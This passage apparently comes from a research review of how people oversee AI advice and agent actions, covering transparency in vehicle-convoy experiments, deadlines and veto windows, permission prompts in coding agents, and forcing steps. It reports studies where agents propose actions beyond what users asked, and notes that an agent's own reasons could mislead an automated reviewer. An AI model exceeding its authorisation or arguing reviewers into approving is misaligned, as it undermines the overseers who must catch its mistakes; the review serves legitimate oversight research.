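In one experiment, a short reason greatly reduced wrong approvals, but adding another detail removed much of the benefit. Wright and colleagues had 60 people supervise a simulated convoy of three vehicles, one carrying its human crew. An automated agent called RoboLeader suggested detours around hazards such as dense fog. Participants learned from a commander's messages whether each hazard had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

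RoboLeader made 18 suggestions to each participant, and six were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the reason for each one, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the information was.

| RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted, out of six |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 (54%) |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.14 (19%) |
| Suggestion, reason and age of the information | 2.65 (44%) |

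The reason probably helped because participants could compare it with what they already knew. Someone who saw that RoboLeader had suggested a detour to avoid fog, and remembered that the fog had cleared, had good grounds to reject the detour. Without the reason, participants had to work out which hazard had prompted the suggestion.

The age of the information was harder to use, because a participant who read that a report was four hours old still couldn't tell whether it was true. Wright and colleagues conclude that this ambiguity made people more complacent. They had predicted that too much information would overwhelm people, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because the last group had both more to read and something ambiguous to interpret. A detail that helped people decide whether to believe the report might not have done any harm.

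The counts in the table cover only wrong suggestions, so they can't show by themselves that people discriminated better.

In a second experiment, participants could also see hazards on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. The benefit of an explanation may therefore depend on what people can already see, so the large drop in the first experiment is not a safe estimate for other displays.

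### The pattern across other systems

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments in aviation, driving, nuclear power, military work and other fields where mistakes can be dangerous. Operators in these experiments tended to perform better with more transparency, usually without extra mental effort.

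The trend was clearest in the six experiments where people responded to proposals. Three of these found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones, while another found no effect on accuracy. The pooled Australian experiments found that transparency helped people accept correct proposals, but not that it helped them reject incorrect ones. Tatasciore and colleagues mention an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often and lowered their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

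When people supervised a system and stepped in if necessary, transparency also tended to help. In one exception, licensed nuclear operators watched an automated system start up a simulated plant. Separate displays showed them everything the automation was doing, but they noticed fewer problems in the plant itself. The reviewers suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. When people could monitor a system but not intervene, there was too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

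Results from forced choices between Plan A and Plan B may not apply to a veto window, because a veto window combines a proposal with supervision.

Fast-changing situations may also reduce the benefit of transparency. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people used an automated aid while the situation kept changing. The aid improved their performance, but they still did worse than the aid alone, and transparency made no significant difference on any measure.

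### Why the results differ from studies of language models

Explanations made people accept more correct advice in both the vehicle experiments and many studies of language models. The results differ mainly on wrong advice, which people also accepted more often with explanations in some of the language-model studies. Several features of the vehicle task could account for the difference, but researchers have tested few of them directly.

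The most plausible cause, and the one implied by the verifiability account, is that the vehicle display contains all the information needed to determine the correct answer, as the mazes did but the used-car listings did not. This remains a conjecture because none of these vehicle experiments removed the map data while keeping the explanation. The 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues comes closest, but it removed the recommendation and kept the data.

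Some direct evidence suggests that practice matters. After training and 20 practice missions, participants completed between 120 and 200 missions, which gave them time to learn where the adviser's errors appeared. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high screen improved d′ in the last block of 50 missions but not in the first. That comparison involved only about 30 students per group, and studying practice was not the experiment's main purpose.

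Feedback after every mission may have helped people learn, but the Australian team never ran the task without it. Gegoff and colleagues recommend testing it without feedback, since real operators may not find out immediately whether they were right. Feedback alone can't be enough, because Bansal's review readers and the people who judged incomes with GPT-4o also received it.

The style of the explanation may matter too. The vehicle adviser shows numbers and symbols without trying to persuade, while a language model usually writes an argument for its answer. None of these experiments tested whether this difference matters, which could be done by having a model turn the same figures into a fluent paragraph. The comparison of drawn and written maze routes comes closest, but it shows how format affects the work of checking and doesn't measure persuasion.

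The participants also scored between 82% and 86% in practice without advice, about as well as the adviser or better. Vaccaro and colleagues found AI help most useful in this situation. Gegoff and colleagues suggest varying the adviser's accuracy well above and below that of unaided people, which would test whether the participants' relative skill explains the results.

### From students to operators

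Nearly all of the Australian participants were students in their late teens or twenties, who worked for course credit and a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. They had just learned the task and were still improving when the experiments ended, so the results can't show whether the benefit of transparency would grow or disappear after months of work. An experienced operator might read the bars at a glance and catch more errors, or might no longer read them.

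Real operators also have more to do and more at stake. The students handled one mission at a time with no interruptions, and a wrong choice cost them part of a bonus. An operator may have to control several vehicles with incomplete information, and a mistake could kill someone. The higher stakes could encourage operators to check more carefully, though their other duties could leave them less time to do it.

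Experiments with professionals are too few to settle the question. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of 17 experiments used people without relevant expertise, and some of the others were small. In one experiment, airline pilots had to approve alternative landing sites for aircraft that couldn't reach their destination. They checked the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent.

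## Experiments with deadlines

An explanation takes time to read, and a veto window may leave little time for it. In several experiments, people who were short of time accepted more of an AI's mistakes. Much less is known about the effect of explanations under a deadline, because most researchers have varied either the deadline or the explanation, but not both.

### Logic puzzles against the clock

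In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants acted as doctors to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, for example that an alien with broken bones, thirst and vomiting can take vitamins. Participants chose one medicine. Of the two correct medicines, the one that treated more symptoms earned a full point and the other earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

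The AI's explanation named an intermediate condition that led to the medicine, such as low blood pressure for tranquillisers. Participants could check this link by tracing the rules. A valid explanation showed that the medicine was correct, but not that it was the best one.

Some participants worked without AI. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation along with the puzzle, and others saw them only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of these three conditions. To create time pressure, the team put two countdown clocks on the screen, one for the whole session and one for the suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. The puzzle clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, but participants could keep working after that.

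In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51% of the AI's wrong or second-best answers without clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was also flawed, because people who had once worked against the clock kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. For the second experiment, the team therefore assigned 316 new people to work for 20 minutes either with clocks or without:

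| Group | Seconds per puzzle, without and with clocks | Average score, without and with clocks | Wrong or second-best advice accepted, without and with clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86 and 44 | 66% and 51% | – |
| Advice first | 76 and 41 | 77% and 74% | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 and 55 | 79% and 76% | 36% and 44% |
| Mixture | 76 and 54 | 73% and 73% | 50% and 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the clocks clearly increased overreliance (p = .008), but the average score fell by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, cites these results to suggest that showing recommendations first may be better when time is short, since people then answer fastest with similar accuracy. That order may suit jobs where speed and average accuracy matter most, but it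 suits overseers less well, because their purpose is to catch mistakes, and people in this group accepted more of them under the clocks.

The paper doesn't separately report how often people accepted the best recommendations, so its figures can't show whether the deadlines lowered discrimination (d′) or just made people more willing to approve (a lower c). They also can't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who got a recommendation also got an explanation.

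Participants differed a good deal in how much they overrelied on the AI, and those who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well. When the team split participants in half by overreliance, the half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did not beat both. This is partly true by definition, since accepting wrong answers lowers the score. But the pattern mostly held when the team sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten.

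Standard personality measures did not reliably predict who would overrely on the AI, so an overseer's past decisions may be a better predictor than a questionnaire. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, overreliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. Answering first slowed the other half of participants without making them noticeably more accurate.

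### The answer people fall back on

Extra time can help people reject bad advice even when the AI gives no explanation. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in separate blocks. The team reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions to create mistakes that the workers could probably recognise.

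Workers rejected 48% of these planted mistakes when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 students, for whom the AI was right three-quarters of the time, they rejected about 10% of its predictions regardless of the time limit. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them spot the AI's mistakes, not just made them more sceptical. Workers couldn't move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by rushing.

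A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The team gave some participants 25 seconds for predictions in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, these participants reached the right answer 37.5% of the time, about the same as people who had 18 seconds for every student (36.4%). A third group had the same time limits as the first but also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". This group was right about 43.8% of the same students, compared with 61.8% for people without AI. The label may have helped because it told people why they had more time. It might have worked just as well without the extra time, but the team did not test this.

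Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Their participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make that decision. The effect of extra time to study the problem at the start depended on the task.

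The findings are compatible if people who run short of time keep the answer they already have. Cao's participants had their own first answer, while Rastogi's workers and the people who saw advice first in the alien puzzles had the AI's. This is a conjecture, and the alien puzzles support it only partly, since people who answered first also accepted somewhat more bad advice under time pressure. If it is right, a veto window is a poor arrangement, because the AI's proposal comes first and takes effect by default.

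Time limits affect professionals too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The related paper *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports average reliance of 0.49 without a limit and 0.55 with one, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). The AI's mistakes overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of cases. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues also note that earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether time limits increase reliance on automation.

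### Deadlines and explanations together

Very few experiments vary both the deadline and the explanation, as a study of veto windows would need to. Recent studies of time limits have mostly varied something other than the explanation. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied how much time people had and when they could use a language model. *The moral decision making during human AI interaction* gave participants acting as drone operators 15 or 4 seconds to decide on an attack, with or without AI advice.

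The experiment that most closely matches a veto window is in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2025). In it, 302 online workers judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews, and could then change their answer. A third of the workers saw only the verdict, a third saw it with highlighted words, and a third saw it with an explanation of fewer than 50 words that ChatGPT had written. Each worker judged eight reviews for a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer, eight with the added risk of losing 80 cents per wrong answer, and eight for which they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

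With no time limit or penalty, workers who saw written explanations switched to correct advice more often than workers who saw none, and they were also more likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Under the 30-second limit, both rates fell significantly and the benefit of explanations disappeared. Among workers who saw no explanation, the limit hardly changed how often they switched to correct advice, but they kept fewer of their correct answers.

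It is surprising that the explanations helped at all, because a separate classifier reached the verdicts and ChatGPT only wrote justifications for them. ChatGPT could have argued for the opposite verdicts just as easily. Its arguments for wrong verdicts may have been less convincing, which would have given attentive readers a clue.

The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Haduong and Smith did not directly test whether the time limit did more harm with explanations than without them. One of their tables lists identical accuracy figures for all three groups, which looks like a copying error. In their statistical model, explanations seem to be linked to keeping fewer correct answers, which contradicts the comparison between groups. The task was also very hard, since people detect these fake reviews only about 55% of the time without help.

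Unlike the deadline, the possible loss of 80 cents made workers take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. More time apparently helps only if people know what to look for, as Rastogi's workers did with the planted mistakes.

The other experiment used the vehicle missions from the University of Western Australia. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the adviser's proposal, and showed them more or less of its reasoning. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. More transparency improved their accuracy overall, but did not reduce the harm done by the shorter deadline.

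Experiments like these may understate how often overseers wrongly approve actions when they have a veto window. Workers in Haduong and Smith's experiment lost their bonus if they answered late, so they had a reason to finish in time. An overseer who is still reading when a veto window closes approves the action by default.

### A time budget for the veto window

An overseer can do little in 30 seconds. Suppose the analyst from the file-server example needs five seconds to notice the alert and see what the AI proposes, and three seconds to decide and press the stop button. Adults read ordinary English prose at roughly 240 words a minute, or four words a second, so in the remaining 22 seconds the analyst could read at most 88 words and would then have no time to check what they said.

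The explanation about the file server is about 28 words long and takes seven seconds to read, which leaves 15 seconds. If the traffic log is one click away, the analyst might just manage to confirm that 40 gigabytes really left the server. The table repeats the calculation for other windows and for longer explanations:

| Veto window | Time for reading and checking | Most words the analyst could read | Left for checking after 28 words | Left after 50 words | Left after 100 words |
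|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2 s | 8 | None | None | None |
| 30 seconds | 22 s | 88 | 15 s | 9.5 s | None |
| 5 minutes | 292 s | 1,168 | 285 s | 279.5 s | 267 s |

With 10 seconds, the analyst can't finish even the short explanation and has time to read only a label such as "low confidence". With five minutes, the length of the explanation hardly matters, because the analyst could still make four one-minute checks after reading 100 words. That might be enough to look up who owns the receiving address or to phone the employee.

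The 30-second result is sensitive to the assumed times for noticing and responding. An analyst looking at another screen who takes 20 seconds to notice the alert has only seven seconds left, which is enough to read the explanation but not to check it. Technical text also takes longer to read than ordinary prose. At three words a second, the short explanation would take more than nine seconds to read, leaving less than 13 to check it.

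An explanation can also take up more time than is needed to read it, as the extremely persuasive texts did in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

The same arithmetic suggests another reason for Haduong and Smith's result. Their workers spent about 20 seconds on each review with a time limit and about 30 seconds on each review without one. Because the workers had ten seconds to spare under the limit, the researchers conclude that they were anxious and rushed. But the reviews were 45 to 120 words long, which takes 11 to 30 seconds to read, and an explanation of nearly 50 words takes about 12 more. If the 20 seconds covered the whole task, many workers can't have read both the review and the explanation in full.

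### Time saved or time used up

A short explanation could save an overseer time by pointing to what needs checking or by doing part of the work. Reading it could also take up time the overseer would have spent checking. If explanations mainly save time, they should help most when the deadline is tight. If they mainly take time away from checking, their benefit should shrink or disappear as the deadline gets shorter.

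The little evidence on written explanations supports the view that they use up time. ChatGPT's explanations of hotel reviews helped workers when there was no time limit, but not when the limit was 30 seconds. The explanations added text to read, and workers still had to judge the same review.

The results for the vehicle displays do not clearly match either prediction. In the earlier experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students made correct decisions about a second faster with the more detailed display, but they did not use that second to catch errors. They also used less than half of the available time, so time was not scarce. Tatasciore and Loft made it scarce by cutting the limit to 12 seconds. If the display mainly saved time, it should have reduced the effect of the shorter limit. It did not, although transparency still improved accuracy on average.

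People don't necessarily spend saved time on checking, even without a strict deadline. When Loft and colleagues let participants pay to verify proposals with a calculator, those with a more transparent adviser bought fewer checks. Explanations are most likely to save useful time on tasks like the vehicle missions, where they supply a calculation the person would otherwise have to do and the correct figures are on the same screen. Written reasons are more likely to take time away from checking on tasks like judging reviews, where they add reading without settling the answer.

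None of these experiments recorded what people checked as a deadline approached. Researchers could do this by giving security analysts real past alerts with a link to the logs, varying the time limit and the length of the explanation, and counting how often analysts opened the logs before time ran out. If analysts opened the right log more often with a 28-word explanation than with none, the explanation would be saving them time that they then spent checking. If they opened fewer logs and approved more false alarms, they would be relying on the explanation instead of checking.

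## Approval of AI agents' actions in everyday use

AI agents that work on a person's computer may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands for programmers, and in its manual mode it asks permission before many of these actions. Usage records and surveys suggest that people approve most requests, often without checking them closely. None of the published records compares requests that give a reason with requests that don't, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effect of explanations.

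### Permission prompts and plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because an overseer with perfect judgment would approve 97% of requests if 97% were sound. Anthropic accepts that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Users' settings are better evidence of impatience, since 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

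Plans tell people more than prompts do about what the agent intends, but other differences could also explain the gap, so it isn't clear evidence that fuller explanations improve judgment. Plans are rarer, so people can give each one more attention. They also come earlier, when changing direction is easy, whereas refusing a command halfway through a task interrupts the work. People may also reject a workable plan because they prefer another approach.

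Developers' accounts support this last point. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and they described negotiating plans with an agent as joint design work. One would ask the agent why it had proposed two classes (units of code) or a particular arrangement of folders. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* about why they interrupt agents. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Nobody has published how many of the rejected plans were unsound, so the 39% could include many mistaken rejections.

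Approval prompts often give people little information to judge an action by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which may not reveal what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 user reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. One example was "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

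### A planted dangerous command

To find out how often people stop an unsound action, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

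Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. The share was about 17% among those who saw it early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked faster from the start.

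Anthropic did not publish how often the testers in the study approved safe prompts. If they approved 97% of them, the rate at which ordinary users approve prompts, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about −1.5. This rough estimate suggests that they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones but were inclined to approve almost anything. The decline over a session could mean that they became worse at noticing danger or more willing to approve everything.

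Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its automated reviewer, called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an incentive to choose a test on which people would do badly, though this doesn't make the testers' result wrong. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command couldn't destroy their own work. A programmer might take more care with their own project, or less after months of harmless prompts. Everyone saw the same kind of prompt, so the test can't show whether an explanation would have raised or lowered the 13.6% figure.

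Anthropic shows the automated reviewer the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's own messages, including its reasons, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a wrong decision. When the company tried including the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. This result only hints that an agent's reasons could mislead a human overseer, because the trial added both kinds of text at once and a software reviewer may not react as a person does.

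### Everyday tasks

People approve many unsound actions even when an agent describes them in ordinary words. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

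One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions a model referred to them, which included all seven excess ones. A third group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing to allow them, forbid them or have the agent ask each time.

| Group | People | Decisions about excess actions | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 34 | 238 | 40% |
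| Decided what the model referred | 44 | 308 | 46% |
| Decided what their own rules referred | 35 | 199 | 67% |

The people who decided every action also approved 94% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.7. This d′ is much higher than the rough estimate for Anthropic's testers. Plain descriptions may have helped, but these people also faced only 18 requests, more than a third of them excessive, while the testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones.

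In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent made a request. The 67% isn't directly comparable with the other rates, because anyone who had forbidden a kind of action never got a request for it. But even counting the actions that rules blocked automatically, this group stopped about 20 percentage points less of the excess than the people who decided every action. When the agent asked to do something that a participant had earlier said it should never do, the participant approved it in 24 of 56 cases. These participants may have had good reasons to reconsider, or a specific request may be harder to refuse than a general one.

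Yan counted an action as excessive if the task didn't require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Someone who approved the lounge pass may have wanted it, particularly as the money wasn't real. Among people who decided on every action, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while no more than 35% approved any of the other six excess actions. The call was the only one of the seven whose description included a purpose, but it was also free and harmless, so the purpose may not have affected approval.

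All three groups saw the same descriptions, so the study can't isolate the effect of giving a reason. Yan suggests that agents could carry out reversible actions after a short countdown unless the user cancels, but the study didn't test this.

### Whether developers read the agent's reasoning

An explanation can only inform an approval if the overseer reads it, and developers say they don't always do so. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. In the survey, 67% said they check an agent's reasoning trace, logs or record of steps. But 42% of those who answered the later questions said they sometimes skip the reasoning or read only part of it because of time, fatigue or too much information.

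When asked about permission requests, 48% of respondents said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Some gave more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called reading every request exhausting, and another had stopped caring because the requests were so similar.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 rarely read reasoning traces while an agent worked, and only glanced at them when they did. Many relied on the agent's plan instead and assumed the agent had followed it. One said the plan was all he looked at and that he didn't care what the agent did in between. A developer who approves a good plan this way may not notice when the agent departs from it. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which left less to monitor. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company.

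Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team wrote on the forum Hacker News in 2026 that the product now hides the model's reasoning by default "since most people don't look at it". Several users replied that they did. One said they stopped the model whenever its reasoning went wrong, and another said they read the reasoning and found instructions they had left out of their request.

The survey and the interviews conflict less than they seem to. Salerno's question combined reasoning with logs and records of steps, and someone who opens a trace once a week could truthfully answer yes. Developers also seem to use reasoning mainly to steer an agent or find out what went wrong, and neither requires reading it before approving a command.

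Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Among developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference well within chance. Knowing about the risks wasn't associated with more caution either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This gap remained after the team adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

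Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what an agent has changed, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives them something concrete to check, as the verifiability account would predict. But careful developers may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. All of these figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command without close review can be sensible.

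### The limits of usage records

Usage records are good evidence of how often people approve actions, how quickly they do it and when they turn the prompts off. They can't show how well people tell sound actions from unsound ones unless someone also establishes which actions were sound. They also can't show the effect of an explanation if the explained actions differ from the unexplained ones in other ways too, as plans do from prompts.

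Users gradually shift towards automatic approval as they gain experience, according to Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic notes that some users may just be adjusting a default they never liked. Wu and colleagues add that, in the same data, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent.

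Anthropic could compare approvals before and after it hid Claude Code's reasoning, but the comparison would not isolate the effect of hiding it. In the same month, the company released a new model and changed how the model decides how long to reason, and users could turn the reasoning display back on.

### A field trial

A randomised trial in ordinary use could separate these causes. Controlled experiments have compared formats for plans and reasoning, but this trial would have to follow people through their own work, where habit and fatigue build up. An agent's developer could recruit users who agree to occasional test prompts and randomly assign each to one of four displays: the command alone, the command with the agent's reason, the command with a preview of what it would change, or all three.

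At a random point, each user would see one harmless imitation of an unsound request, as Anthropic's testers did. The agent should write the reason for it, as it does for real requests, because otherwise the trial would measure how well the researchers write justifications. Engineers who didn't know which display a user had seen or what the user had decided would then judge whether a sample of the genuine requests was sound. This would show how often users approve sound actions, which Anthropic's test did not measure.

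The results would show whether the agent's reasons mainly lower c and whether previews raise d′. Wu and colleagues propose a hypothesis close to the one about previews for future work. Randomly timing the test prompts would also show whether any benefit lasts beyond the fiftieth prompt. Users who expect test prompts may be more alert than usual, but this would affect all four groups.

With one planted request per person, the trial would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20% in the share who stop the request. The total would be about 2,400 people, a little over twice as many as Anthropic tested.

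## Comparisons of ways to present the AI's case

Researchers have tried many alternatives to showing people a recommendation with a reason, including delaying the advice, adding sources, replacing the recommendation with evidence for and against it, and having two AIs argue opposite sides. The displays that reduced wrong approvals mostly gave people something other than a longer argument for the AI's answer, such as time to form their own view or a source that could contradict the AI. Several also slowed people down or led them to reject more good advice.

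### Deciding or waiting before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and short time-outs.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It picked the right ingredient to remove on 75% of meals. On the rest, that ingredient was missing from its list, so workers could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

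Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers who saw the suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for workers in the other three groups. Those three groups did not differ reliably from one another, so a click may work as well as a 30-second wait, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

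Forcing made little difference to overall accuracy. Workers picked the right ingredient on 57% of meals with forcing and 56% without. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The published averages imply that they accepted about 67% of right suggestions with forcing and 72% without. On these rough figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2, so workers seem to have become a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and less ready to approve either.

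Even with forcing, the AI's mistakes made workers much less accurate. On the meals the AI got wrong, workers found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, 27% with forcing and 49% with no AI. Workers also found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that picks the approval screen its staff say they prefer could therefore let more mistakes through.

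Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Forcing can also slow people down. In the alien puzzles by Swaroop and colleagues, having to answer first added about 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure.

### Sources and visible contradictions

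*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared giving explanations to giving links to sources. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI gave its answer to each question and was right on half of them. It gave some answers alone and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both.

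| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | 58 s |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 64 s |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 79 s |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 82 s |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the team had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, raising d′ from −0.33 to 0.15 and leaving c almost unchanged, but added about 20 seconds per question. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Adding an explanation to the sources seemed to undo most of the sources' benefit on wrong answers, raising acceptance of those answers from 68% back up to 77%.

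The links helped partly because they led to real pages that were usually accurate, even when the AI's answer was wrong. Someone who opened a link could see that the page contradicted the AI. A defender AI that selected only log entries supporting its proposal would not give an analyst that chance.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link accepted its answer 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had links but didn't open them. People who opened links also spent longer on a question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

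People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanation contradicted itself: 70%, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In one, the AI wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. No explanation of a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also lead people to reject right answers. If contradictions do help people catch wrong answers, training an AI to write more consistent explanations without making its answers more accurate would remove a useful warning sign.

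### Evidence without a recommendation

People may judge evidence better if they don't know what the AI concluded from it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked online raters to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A second AI searched the web and could show raters its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The team tested ten forms of help, focusing on sentences this second AI was unsure about.

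Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI judged correctly and no worse on those it got wrong. This is rare, because most displays that help people accept good advice also lead them to accept bad advice. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the displays that pushed them towards an answer began to do harm.

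Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed a scheme in which the AI need not recommend anything. The person picks a possibility to consider, and the AI supplies evidence for and against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a display using a statistical measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

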